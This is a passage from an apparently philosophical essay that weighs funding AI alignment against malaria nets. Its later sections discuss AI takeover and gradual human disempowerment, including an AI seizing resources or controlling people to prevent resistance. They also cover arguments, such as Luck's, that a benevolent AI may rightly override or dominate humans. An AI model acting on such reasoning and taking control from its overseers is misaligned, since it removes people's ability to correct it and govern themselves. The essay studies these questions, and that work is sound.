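Whether the risk will fall sharply is therefore crucial for a totalist, and Thorstad doubts that it will. He considers the hopes that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that settling other planets will protect us. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, for example, but Ord puts the total natural risk at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole.

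In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by placing civilization under the control of a single system able to manage other risks. This possibility matters most for alignment. If people have to make the transition to superintelligence only once, and an aligned system then protects them from engineered pandemics and war, the last row of the table could be roughly right. Such a system would bring its own dangers, and nobody has good evidence about how low the later risk would be. Thorstad's doubts about wisdom, wealth and space settlement therefore don't settle whether the totalist case for alignment succeeds.

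### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

Aversion to risk can lead a totalist to oppose humanity's survival. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows a rational person to give extra weight to the worst possibilities. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a reduced probability of doing at least that well. In Pettigrew's main example, the reduced probability is the original raised to the power 1.5. This is moderate caution, which values an even chance of 100 good years or none at about 35 years instead of 50.

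His model has four possible futures, and the unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy life. The last column follows from his formula.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight after allowing for risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
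| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By ordinary expected value, the happy future outweighs the miserable one by 100 to 1. A donation that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and makes all the other futures proportionally more likely, is worth about a billion very happy years. After adjusting for risk, the miserable future outweighs the happy one by almost 5 to 1, so the cautious totalist should prefer a charity that works toward a peaceful end for humanity. With these inputs, this preference reverses the one from ordinary expected value once the exponent exceeds about 1.4.

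Pettigrew presents this argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for extinction. Its result also depends on what the happy future contains. With an exponent of 1.5, the result would reverse if art, knowledge and other goods made that future about three times as valuable.

For alignment, the most questionable assumption is that preventing extinction makes the happy and miserable futures more likely in the same proportion. Pettigrew finds that a moderately cautious person would favour survival if the charity also improved the odds of a good future, though a more cautious person would need a larger improvement. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), a reply to Pettigrew, argues that even if great caution were right, it might be better to reduce the dangers humanity would face later than to avoid them through extinction. A cautious totalist therefore has reason to fund alignment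 work that makes terrible futures less likely, but less reason to fund work that only keeps humanity alive.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who aren't cautious themselves should use a cautious rule when they choose for others. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers deciding whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, he concludes that everyone should weigh humanity's prospects cautiously.

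Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's own attitudes to risk. In an example from Mogensen's 2022 draft, two cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok, can each have a well-being of 5 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 11 and the other 0. If each squares the probability of winning, the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, so both refuse it. But the total is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it. Pettigrew's method applies caution to the total, which carries no risk, so it ranks the toss higher even though neither of them wants it.

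To respect people's attitudes, we would have to evaluate each person's prospects and then combine the results. This fails when the choice is about extinction, because someone who exists in only some of the outcomes has no level of well-being in the others. Mogensen tests a modified version that first evaluates each possible population separately. In one case, adding a person with a good life to one possible outcome lowers the score from 6.67 to 4.56, even though it affects no one else.

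Pettigrew replied that we have to justify to other people the degree of caution we adopt, not the choice we then make. Mogensen answers that two people who both oppose a gamble would hardly accept this as a defence of imposing it on them. Mogensen's answer seems right, and it removes the main reason for imposing caution on every totalist. Pettigrew's model still applies to totalists who are themselves cautious.

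For a presentist, caution usually has the opposite effect, because everyone's death is close to the worst outcome they recognize. With an exponent of 1.5, a 5% risk of extinction receives a weight of 7.4%. Lowering the risk to 4% reduces that weight by about 1.5 points rather than 1, so the presentist's reason to prevent extinction grows by about half.

Some donors, however, mainly want to avoid the risk that their own money will achieve nothing. At the presentist's break-even, $1 billion spent on alignment has a one-in-41,500 chance of saving 8.3 billion people. If we apply the same exponent to that chance, the programme is worth only about 1,000 lives, and the nets are 200 times better. This attitude is understandable, but the people at risk have no reason to share it, because it gives weight to the donor's wish to have helped.

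### When nobody can supply the probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities, and for alignment many of the important ones are guesses. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed methods for planning under deep uncertainty, when planners can't agree on probabilities or don't trust them. The accompanying rule, robust satisficing, is to choose a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible scenarios. Unlike Slote's satisficing, this is a response to ignorance, and someone who wants to do as much good as possible can still adopt it.

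The five cost assumptions from the discussion of government spending are a convenient test. The table shows how many existing people $1 billion would save in expectation under each, assuming that the nets save 200,000 in every case.

| Assumption about alignment spending | All to alignment | Half to each |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, using the guess by 80,000 Hours | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, less cautious | 104,000 | 152,000 |
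| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 21,000 | 110,000 |
| Lewis | 8,300 | 104,000 |
| Jones, baseline | 700 | 100,000 |

If saving 10,000 lives is good enough, funding alignment alone meets the standard in three of the five cases, and funding nets alone meets it in all five. If the standard is a million lives, alignment meets it in one case and nets in none. Splitting the money meets the lower standard in every case and the higher one under Lifland's assumption. A donor who wants a reliable minimum and some chance of a very large benefit can therefore justify funding both. Someone who maximized expected lives saved would instead put everything into whichever option saved more lives on average.

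In their 2022 paper *Tough Enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing avoids relying on probabilities. Counting the cases in which a policy passes seems to treat them as equally likely, and a planner who added three pessimistic estimates to the table would make alignment look worse without learning anything. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best robust policy. They discuss possible justifications from decision theory and from voting theory, where each scenario is somewhat like a voter who approves or rejects a policy.

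The rule avoids the deadlock of Lashkari's worst-case rule, which could favour either high spending or none. But someone still has to choose the scenarios and the standard. If a donor sets the standard to rule out a few-percent chance of everyone's death, funding only nets fails that standard in every scenario where the danger is real.

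## Claims of individuals and the value of humanity itself

Almost all the calculations so far add up benefits across people, so a tiny gain for each of 8.3 billion people can outweigh one person's life. Contractualists reject this kind of addition. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) gives an example in which a bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make every passenger late. Most people think she must stop it, however many passengers would be late.

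In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualist theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. The objection must be personal, meaning that it concerns the objector's own well-being, rights or treatment. Objections are also weighed one at a time, so several people can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's.

### Which objections to extinction survive

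Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies Scanlon's test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She argues that only the last two count.

In her view, people who are never born have no complaint, because nobody bears the burden of never existing. Existence isn't an interest, since a person has to exist before having any interests. And if possible people could object to not being created, every couple would constantly be wronging the countless children they don't conceive. The loss of civilization provides an impersonal reason, so it counts only indirectly, for example if it stops someone from living by values important to them.

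It follows that the wrongness of extinction depends on how it happens. If everyone freely decided to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, nobody would have a complaint. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would wrong 8.3 billion people, but the end of the species would not make it any more wrong.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. Following Derek Parfit's last paper, they argue that existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. If so, we can fail possible people by withholding a good life from them. They add that possible people's claims need not be as strong as those of existing people, which may avoid the absurd result about unconceived children.

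Even if they are right, contractualism does not support the argument from the size of the future. If 10¹⁷ possible people each had a claim to exist, a contractualist still couldn't add the claims together.

### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualists disagree about how to judge complaints when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a million people, exactly one of whom will die of a disease. A pill would save that person but make everyone who takes it nauseous. If we judge by each person's prospects beforehand, nobody has reason to want the pill, because the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death. But one person will in fact die without the pill, and if we judge by what will happen, that person's complaint outweighs each complaint about nausea.

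Suppose now that a programme would cut everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, and that the same resources could instead save one identified patient who would otherwise die. The programme saves 830,000 people in expectation. Curran's reasoning gives these verdicts:

| How we judge complaints | Complaints if we don't run the programme | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By each person's prospects beforehand | 8.3 billion people each miss a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping death | Save the patient |
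| By what happens, if each person's risk is separate | About 830,000 people die | Run the programme |
| By what happens, if everyone lives or dies together | 8.3 billion possible deaths, each discounted by 99.99% | Save the patient |

One chance in 10,000 is roughly an American's annual risk of dying in a car accident, while the patient faces almost certain death. If we compare the claims one at a time, the patient's is always stronger.

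This verdict reverses if we judge by what happens to people and their risks are independent, as with many diseases. Without the programme, between 827,000 and 833,000 people will almost certainly die, and each has as strong a complaint as the patient. Contractualists generally accept that we may save the larger number when the individual claims are equally strong.

But an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is a shared risk. No possible outcome involves 830,000 deaths, and the programme makes no difference to anyone's survival in 9,999 cases out of 10,000. The choice between the two ways of judging complaints therefore matters for AI harms that affect people separately, such as mistakes in medical advice, but not for extinction.

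Some philosophers allow harms to different people to be added up when the competing harms are similar enough. For example, they would prevent ten people from becoming quadriplegic rather than save one person from death. On one test, harms are similar enough if a person may refuse to bear the smaller harm even when bearing it would spare a stranger the larger one. In Curran's example, a man sees a child choking across a slightly dangerous road. He ought to cross, so a tiny risk of death is too small to compete with a likely death. On this test, saving the patient still takes priority over a small cut in extinction risk, which lowers each person's risk of death only slightly.

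Larger cuts in risk could be enough to take priority. Nobody has to accept a 10% risk of death to save a stranger, so a cut of ten percentage points would give each person a claim that counts, and 8.3 billion such claims would be overwhelming. Most of the spending programmes discussed earlier would cut the risk by less than one point. Only Gan's scenario, in which an AI company diverts a large share of its computing power to safety, cuts it by more than ten. On this intermediate view, donors therefore have little reason to put alignment first, but an AI company could have a very strong one.

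### Volcanoes and bed nets

Many people will think these verdicts count against contractualism. Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all 10 million people in a city. The government could pay engineers to protect the city, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, or spend the money on treating one dying patient. Surely it may protect the city, yet the reasoning above favours the patient.

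Her main reply is that we should judge programmes as a whole. If a government protected about 2,400 such cities, each with its own volcano, it would have a 70% chance of saving at least one. This reply helps much less with extinction, because there is only one humanity. Even a programme that completely removed a 5% risk would have a 95% chance of making no difference.

Curran also points out that earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives in an earthquake, while efforts to shape the distant future may not work at all. Alignment research falls somewhere in between, since researchers may test it on real systems within years, but nobody has measured how much it reduces the risk. Curran thinks a plausible theory should let us prepare for catastrophes and also forbid letting the man on the track die, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

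Bed nets also spread their benefits across many people, but less thinly. If, for illustration, it costs $25 to protect a child, and $5,000 protects 200 children and saves one life, each child's risk of death falls by half a percentage point. At the presentist's break-even, $1 billion of alignment work lowers each person's risk by only 0.0024 percentage points. A child's claim to a net is then about 200 times stronger than anyone's claim to the research, although both save the same number of lives per dollar. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* reaches a similar verdict in favor of the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes nets.

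### Risks that nobody agreed to

A developer who launches an unsafe system creates a danger, whereas a donor who buys bed nets instead of funding alignment only fails to reduce one. But Bostrom's model implied that, at any risk below about 97%, launching would give the average person a longer life expectancy than never launching. Could someone who gained in this way still complain about the launch?

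Whichever launch date the developers choose, somebody has a serious complaint, because some people would do better with an earlier launch and others with a later one. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting 13 years instead of launching now adds about 300 years to the expected lifespan of someone with 60 years left, but subtracts about 360 years from that of someone with ten years left.

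People can also object to how others treat them. Finneron-Burns lists rights, fair treatment and living a self-governed life among the personal reasons. Häggström's objection that Bostrom never mentions consent is of this kind. To justify a launch, developers would need a principle that lets them expose others to a grave risk whenever they calculate that doing so would lengthen lives. People could reasonably reject that principle because it would deny them a say in a decision about their own survival.

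Developers can reasonably reply that ordinary life is full of risks that nobody individually accepted. Curran gives the example of a new flight path that saves many passengers time but slightly raises the chance that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. Most people would allow it. If everyone had a veto over every risk, nobody could drive a car or build a power station. Delaying AI would also mean that some people die waiting for better medicine, and they haven't agreed to wait.

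Judged by what happens, the complaints of people who would die during a delay may even be stronger than those of potential victims of a catastrophe. Many of the deaths during the delay are nearly certain without the new medicine, while each potential victim's complaint is discounted because the delay would lower the risk by only a few percentage points.

This reply shows that developers can't be required to get everyone's consent, but it leaves open whether they need some people's. A 5% risk of death is about 500 times an American's annual risk from car accidents, and drivers are subject to laws that voters can change. The reply also treats killing people as equivalent to failing to save them. Most people think a doctor may not kill one patient to save two others, and those who agree should give extra weight to complaints against the launch. Someone who sees no moral difference between killing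 and failing to save will find the reply much more persuasive.

The contractualist case for alignment is therefore stronger for developers than for donors. A company that wants to launch a dangerous system owes it to the people it would endanger to make the system acceptably safe or not launch it. A donor who buys bed nets doesn't wrong anyone by leaving the company to pay for its own safety research.

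### Preserving what we value

Other philosophers think humanity's survival matters apart from anyone's welfare. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to imagine knowing that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He expects that most of us would be deeply dismayed, although we wouldn't be there to experience it, because valuing something normally includes wanting it to last. He thinks we would react this way without working out whether the end of all suffering made up for the end of all joy.

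Many activities would also lose their point if humanity were about to die out. Cancer researchers, for example, often expect success only in the distant future, and a cure is valuable mainly because it would help many people over a long time. Scheffler argues that much of what we care about in our own lives depends on our confidence that humanity will survive.

This gives people alive today a personal stake in what comes after them, which even a contractualist might accept as a reason. But the effect on their lives depends on their knowing that the end is coming. A sudden AI catastrophe would kill the cancer researchers without first making them doubt the value of their work.

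In a 2018 book, Scheffler named four kinds of reason for caring about future generations. Greaves lists them in a review as interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. She objects that if reasons of interest are self-interested, it would be grotesque to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Her objection will have less force for someone who denies that creating happy people adds value.

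Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that humanity is valuable for its own sake, partly because of its capacities for reasoning, morality and art. On this view, we should respond to that value by protecting humanity, which doesn't require making it as numerous as possible. This explains why someone might want humanity to last for a million years without wanting a larger population in any one year.

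Finneron-Burns replies in *‘Humanity’* that humanity is more like a forest than like the Great Sphinx. We can protect the Sphinx without building another, but trees die, so protecting a forest requires planting new ones. Frick's view must therefore give us some reason to create people, although not to create as many as we can.

She also asks what has to survive. If a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, the species would continue without the capacities Frick values. If those capacities are what matter, humanity in the relevant sense might even continue without human beings. This complicates an argument for alignment, because an AI that killed everyone but went on to produce art and science might preserve part of what Frick values. Someone who values this particular species and its history would regard such an AI as a poor substitute.

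Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not in misery. Owen Clifton notes, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, that total happiness doesn't capture this difference, because a large enough dystopia can contain more net happiness than a utopia.

### Doubts about conservatism

Conservatism about value is the preference for keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Mogensen doubts that it supports human survival as strongly as its defenders think. The greedy neutrality of extra lives, discussed earlier with the procreation asymmetry, can cancel the value of preserving humanity just as it cancels other benefits.

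Mogensen also questions whether humanity is suitable for conservation in this sense. G. A. Cohen, who developed this form of conservatism, applied it only to things that are valuable on the whole, which excludes unjust institutions with some good features. Mogensen thinks humanity would probably fail this condition if its future contained so much suffering that a totalist would prefer extinction. Robert Nozick went further and wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy.

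Conservatives who value other species have a further reason for doubt, because humans threaten those species much as people fear AI will threaten humans. Over the past 500 years, vertebrate species have died out at least as fast as in the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could reach a similar scale within about three centuries.

These doubts are serious, but some are stronger than others. Nozick's judgment condemns billions of people for crimes they didn't commit. The damage to other species shows that people should stop destroying them, but a conservative can want that and still want humanity to survive. The problem of greedy neutrality is harder to answer, though it affects only those who think adding good lives is neutral and judge outcomes by their overall value.

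### Excellence, the past and civilizational virtue

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as science and art, apart from how happy it makes anyone. Parfit thought they should fear extinction because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Mogensen replies that more achievement isn't always better. Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If we similarly judge humanity by its average level of excellence, a long, comfortable decline could make its history worse.

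Thomas Hurka suggests that the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain is worth the most, and that each repetition is worth less than the last. If so, humanity may eventually run short of new things to achieve. Even well-aligned AI could hasten this by making discoveries first, which perfectionists would count as a loss unless they also value the achievements of machines. Perfectionism therefore supports alignment only with further assumptions about what people would do with the future that alignment protects.

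In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord also gives reasons for preventing extinction that are based on the past and on humanity's character. Each generation inherits knowledge and institutions from earlier ones, and can repay them only by passing the inheritance on. Kaczmarek and Beard similarly argue in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that if people made great sacrifices beyond their duty, reasonably expecting to make some greater good possible, we wrong them by failing to promote that good. But the doctors who risked their lives fighting disease wanted children to survive, so buying bed nets may honour them just as much as preventing extinction would.

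Ord also treats humanity as an agent with virtues and vices. A civilization that ignores risks to its whole future is imprudent, and one that puts its present generation far above later ones is impatient. This criticism applies to a reckless AI launch regardless of how many people might live in the future. It doesn't determine how much to spend on reducing risk, since a prudent person spends only part of their income on insurance, and compassion, which is also a virtue, can favor other uses of the money.

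### What survival would have to be worth

Frick takes no position on how strong our reasons to preserve humanity are, so a donor comparing alignment with bed nets has to decide that. The table shows how much humanity's survival must be worth, on top of the lives of everyone now alive, for $1 billion of alignment work to match the 200,000 lives that the same money would save through nets. It uses the earlier cost estimates and treats every catastrophe as extinction.

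| Assumption about alignment spending | Existing people saved by $1 billion | Extra value of survival needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, using the guess by 80,000 Hours | 2.8 million | None |
| Shulman and Thornley, less cautious | 104,000 | 7.7 billion lives |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 21,000 | 72 billion lives |
| Lewis | 8,300 | 190 billion lives |
| Jones, baseline | 700 | 2.4 trillion lives |

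Someone who thinks the end of humanity would add a loss about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive should put alignment ahead of nets on Shulman and Thornley's less cautious estimate, but not on the three below it. For alignment to come first on Lewis's estimate, humanity's survival would have to be worth 23 times as much as all those lives. Frick's and Scheffler's arguments neither establish nor rule out a value that high.

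Many people who value humanity for its own sake will refuse to equate that value with a number of lives. They can still condemn a company that risks human survival for a few months' lead over its competitors. But without such a number, they can't use humanity's value to rank alignment work above bed nets that save children's lives.

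## Loss of human control without mass death

An AI catastrophe need not kill anyone. The 5% median in the 2023 survey includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important. If AI took over those decisions, nobody died, and daily life became more comfortable, a presentist who funded alignment to prevent billions of early deaths would need a different reason to fund it.

### How institutions could stop needing people

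*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, taxes and cooperation, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep the population healthy and educated. AI could remove that need, which would also make it harder for people to steer institutions deliberately.

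In the economy, the process has three steps.

1. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they can work.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most jobs. Firms that insist on human workers, or on close human oversight, lose to competitors that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which speeds up the change.
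3. Income stops flowing mainly to workers, so human consumers have less influence over what firms produce.

People might lose influence but still live well on dividends or a basic income, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs, which could lead to extinction. Only relative disempowerment fits the assumption that nobody dies.

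Governments have educated and consulted their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would be in a similar position. It could also automate its police and army, so it would no longer have to worry that they might refuse an order.

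Culture has also depended on people. Customs and ideologies that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems could create and spread ideas whose survival doesn't depend on human communities, and could do so faster than people learn to resist the harmful ones.

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to redistribute the profits from AI, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income. This would make it more important that the government stays responsive to them, and it would have less reason to do so because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

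Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't estimate how likely the outcome is. Oil states are their best evidence, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still be accountable to them if its institutions are strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power, though strikes, bans or a political backlash could interrupt it.

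### Bales on sudden takeover

Misaligned systems might instead seize power quickly. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. On the simplest argument they would, because one side's gain in power is the other's loss. Bales replies that this confuses power over people, which disempowers them when it is illegitimate, with the power to achieve things, which need not disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and also leaves patients able to do more. AI systems would mainly seek the power to achieve things, because money and technology help with almost any goal.

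Whether people lose out therefore also depends on the AI's goals and how strong it is relative to them. A system with modest goals needs few resources and has little reason to run civilization, but one whose goals would benefit from unlimited resources might take everything, including what people need to live. An AI might also have reason to control people, either to use their labour or to prevent their resistance. It would have to be strong enough to control them but still weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Even then, trade might serve its goals better than force. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require very strong assumptions, and that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative.

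In one of Bales's cases, people keep most of Earth's resources and run their own societies, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity has then lost almost all influence over the future of civilization, yet people's lives and politics could continue much as before. Bales mostly leaves open how bad each of his outcomes would be, but someone who counts only people alive today should regard this one as a small loss. Hardly any of those people had plans for the rest of the galaxy, and they care much more about control over their own societies.

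### Four losses under a benevolent ruler

Imagine an AI that replaces every government tomorrow. It cures diseases, doubles incomes, and lets people choose their own jobs, partners and beliefs. But it makes all the laws itself, and nobody can remove it.

| Possible loss | What it means | Under the benevolent ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Worse welfare | People's lives go less well | None in health or wealth; otherwise it depends on what makes a life go well |
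| Individual choice | People have fewer options in their own lives | None, and probably a gain |
| Collective self-government | People no longer decide together how to run their society | Complete |
| Domination | Someone could interfere in people's choices at will, even if they never do | Complete |

Domination is the central idea in Philip Pettit's political philosophy. On his definition, someone dominates you to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in choices you are in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to follow your interests as you see them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an image in which open doors don't make you free if a doorkeeper can close them more or less at will.

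Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow answers that we would still be pets, however kind our owner. Elected governments also interfere in people's lives, but citizens can challenge their decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow them. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Sparrow therefore requires that an AI be unable to harm us, as well as unwilling. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and he warns that fixing an AI's motives permanently would make any mistake in them more dangerous. He concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously have strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

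People can govern themselves and still be dominated, for example by an AI that leaves elected parliaments in charge but can overrule them at any moment. They might also lose control without being dominated. In the gradual scenario, competing firms and automated agencies might run society with nobody in charge, and Pettit's definition of domination may not apply there because it requires an agent whose will decides.

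### Which theories of well-being count a loss

According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes. On this view, the benevolent ruler makes people worse off only if its power frightens them, and Sparrow expects people to worry that their luck will run out. But the ruler could prevent this worry by hiding its power, and a hedonist would have to count the deception as an improvement.

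Desire theories hold that a person's life goes better the more of their desires are fulfilled. People who want to live in a self-governing society lose something under the ruler, even if they never find out. Others may lose nothing. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) reports that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, has said he would like to be the family pet and be looked after. A ruler that controlled culture could also teach people to want what they already had. A simple desire theory would imply that these people lose nothing, while a version based on what people would want if nobody had manipulated them might still imply a large loss.

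Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. If the list includes taking part in governing one's society, everyone under the ruler loses that good, though better health may outweigh the loss.

Someone who accepts Pettit's view can also object to the ruler without claiming that it makes anyone's life worse. Pettit thinks free citizens should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or deference. A person can value that status for its own sake, just as many people would object to being enslaved even if they were treated well.

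### Little control today, and control by delegation

One could object that most people have little control to lose. A single vote almost never decides a national election, and billions of people can't vote their governments out. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. The dictator's subjects might gain a great deal from a benevolent AI without losing any self-government, because they had none.

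Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests the reply that dictators still need people to run the economy and staff the police, and those people can refuse. The investment in education that South Korea and Taiwan needed helped turn both countries into democracies within two generations. Under an AI ruler that needed nobody, people would also lose this chance of change. The objection is still partly right, because each person's share of control is tiny, and anyone who values it only for its effect on their own life loses little. People who care about belonging to a society that governs itself lose more.

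Another objection is that people can hand over control and remain free. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach deciding how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Voters similarly let central banks set interest rates. But *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that central bank independence works partly because legislators can change the bank's mandate, and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule an AI is of little use if nobody can exercise it. If the AI's power comes from being far more capable than its overseers, replacing officials or rewriting its mandate won't solve this problem.

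Perhaps everyone could have a loyal AI representative instead. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises doubts about this with two examples. In the first, states in an arms race each have their own AI diplomats. The diplomats might fail to reach a settlement because they compete to make binding threats, or because the weaker ones fear that any complicated deal will eventually leave them powerless. The second compares people to monkeys in a forest beside a city where humans make every important decision. The monkeys have human advocates, some better than others, but even a perfectly loyal advocate would make deals that the monkeys couldn't check.

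Luck questions whether domination by a good ruler is bad at all, and argues that if Sparrow were right, we should also hope that God doesn't exist, because nobody could overthrow God either. Luck imagines a friendly AI stopping future humans who, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy every other civilization. In Luck's view, we should want as much freedom as we can have while still allowing someone to intervene when that is right. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because children couldn't otherwise receive the care and intimacy they need.

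The space war example shows that domination can protect outsiders, but not that it is good for the people subject to it. Luck concedes that the AI acts against those people's interests as they see them at the time. And parents lose most of their power when their children grow up. Luck is right that freedom is one good among several, but that leaves open how much of the other goods it is worth giving up for freedom.

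### Control against years of healthy life

The limits on the risk of death in Bostrom's model also apply to the share of life's value that people lose when a benevolent AI ruler takes control, because losing a tenth of each year's value lowers expected value as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing every year. If people would live 1,400 years under the ruler, as Bostrom assumes, accepting it is better than never building superintelligence unless losing control takes away more than 97% of each year's value, or 44% with discounting at 3% a year. If they would live only 60 more years, the limit is a third.

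People's behaviour gives mixed evidence about the true figure. Many have risked their lives for self-government, but millions have moved for better wages to countries where they can't vote. Most of those migrants could go home again, an option nobody under the AI ruler would have.

The comparison also leaves out the outcome that alignment work aims for, in which AI brings the same medicine and people stay in control. If that outcome is achievable, people gain the extra years either way, and even a small loss of control is a reason to prefer the aligned system. Decades of healthy life count against human control only if keeping control would delay the medicine or make it worse.

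How much a donor should pay to reduce the risk of losing control depends on the size of the loss. The table assumes that losing control would take the same fraction of value from every remaining year of life of the 8.3 billion people alive today. It shows how much $1 billion of alignment work must lower the probability of that outcome to match the 200,000 lives that the same money would save if spent on nets.

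| Value lost from each year | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 points |
| 10% | 0.024 points |
| A third | 0.0072 points |
| All of it (death) | 0.0024 points |

Lifland's optimistic figure implies that each billion dollars cuts existential risk by about 0.033 percentage points. If alignment spending reduced the risk of losing control at the same rate, it would match the nets once losing control removed about 7% of the value of each year of life. On Shulman and Thornley's less cautious assumption, each billion dollars cuts the risk by 0.00125 percentage points, and alignment spending does less good than the nets in every row of the table.

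A rich government can justify spending with a smaller reduction in risk. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values for American lives and for discounting, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it lowers the probability of losing control by about 0.0085 percentage points, assuming that losing control removes a tenth of each year's value. Jones's quick formula gave a reduction of 0.0045 points for a programme of that size. If all of that reduction applied to loss of control, the programme would break even if losing control removed about a fifth of each year's value.

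Nobody has measured what fraction of their remaining life people would give up to avoid a loss of human control. A presentist who thinks this loss would be serious but bearable has some reason to fund alignment, but on most estimates not enough to put it ahead of bed nets. A presentist who would give up a third of their remaining life to avoid it has a reason about a third as strong as the reason to prevent everyone's death.

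### Human control in the statements of 2026

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives two main reasons. The safety reason is that AI may soon improve itself in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. The political reason is that AI's future, in Burnham's words, "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which would rule out even a benevolent AI ruler.

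A letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, supports the first reason. They told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

OpenAI went further the same day. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future (also quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to loosen those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives their reasons, which include individual agency and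 freedom as well as humanity's control of its future. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Sparrow makes much the same point, but he would stop the research, while OpenAI intends to keep building smarter AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a "speed limit" that day and announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei gave better security and better alignment as the main reasons. Both concern the system's safety and would apply even if self-government had no value of its own.

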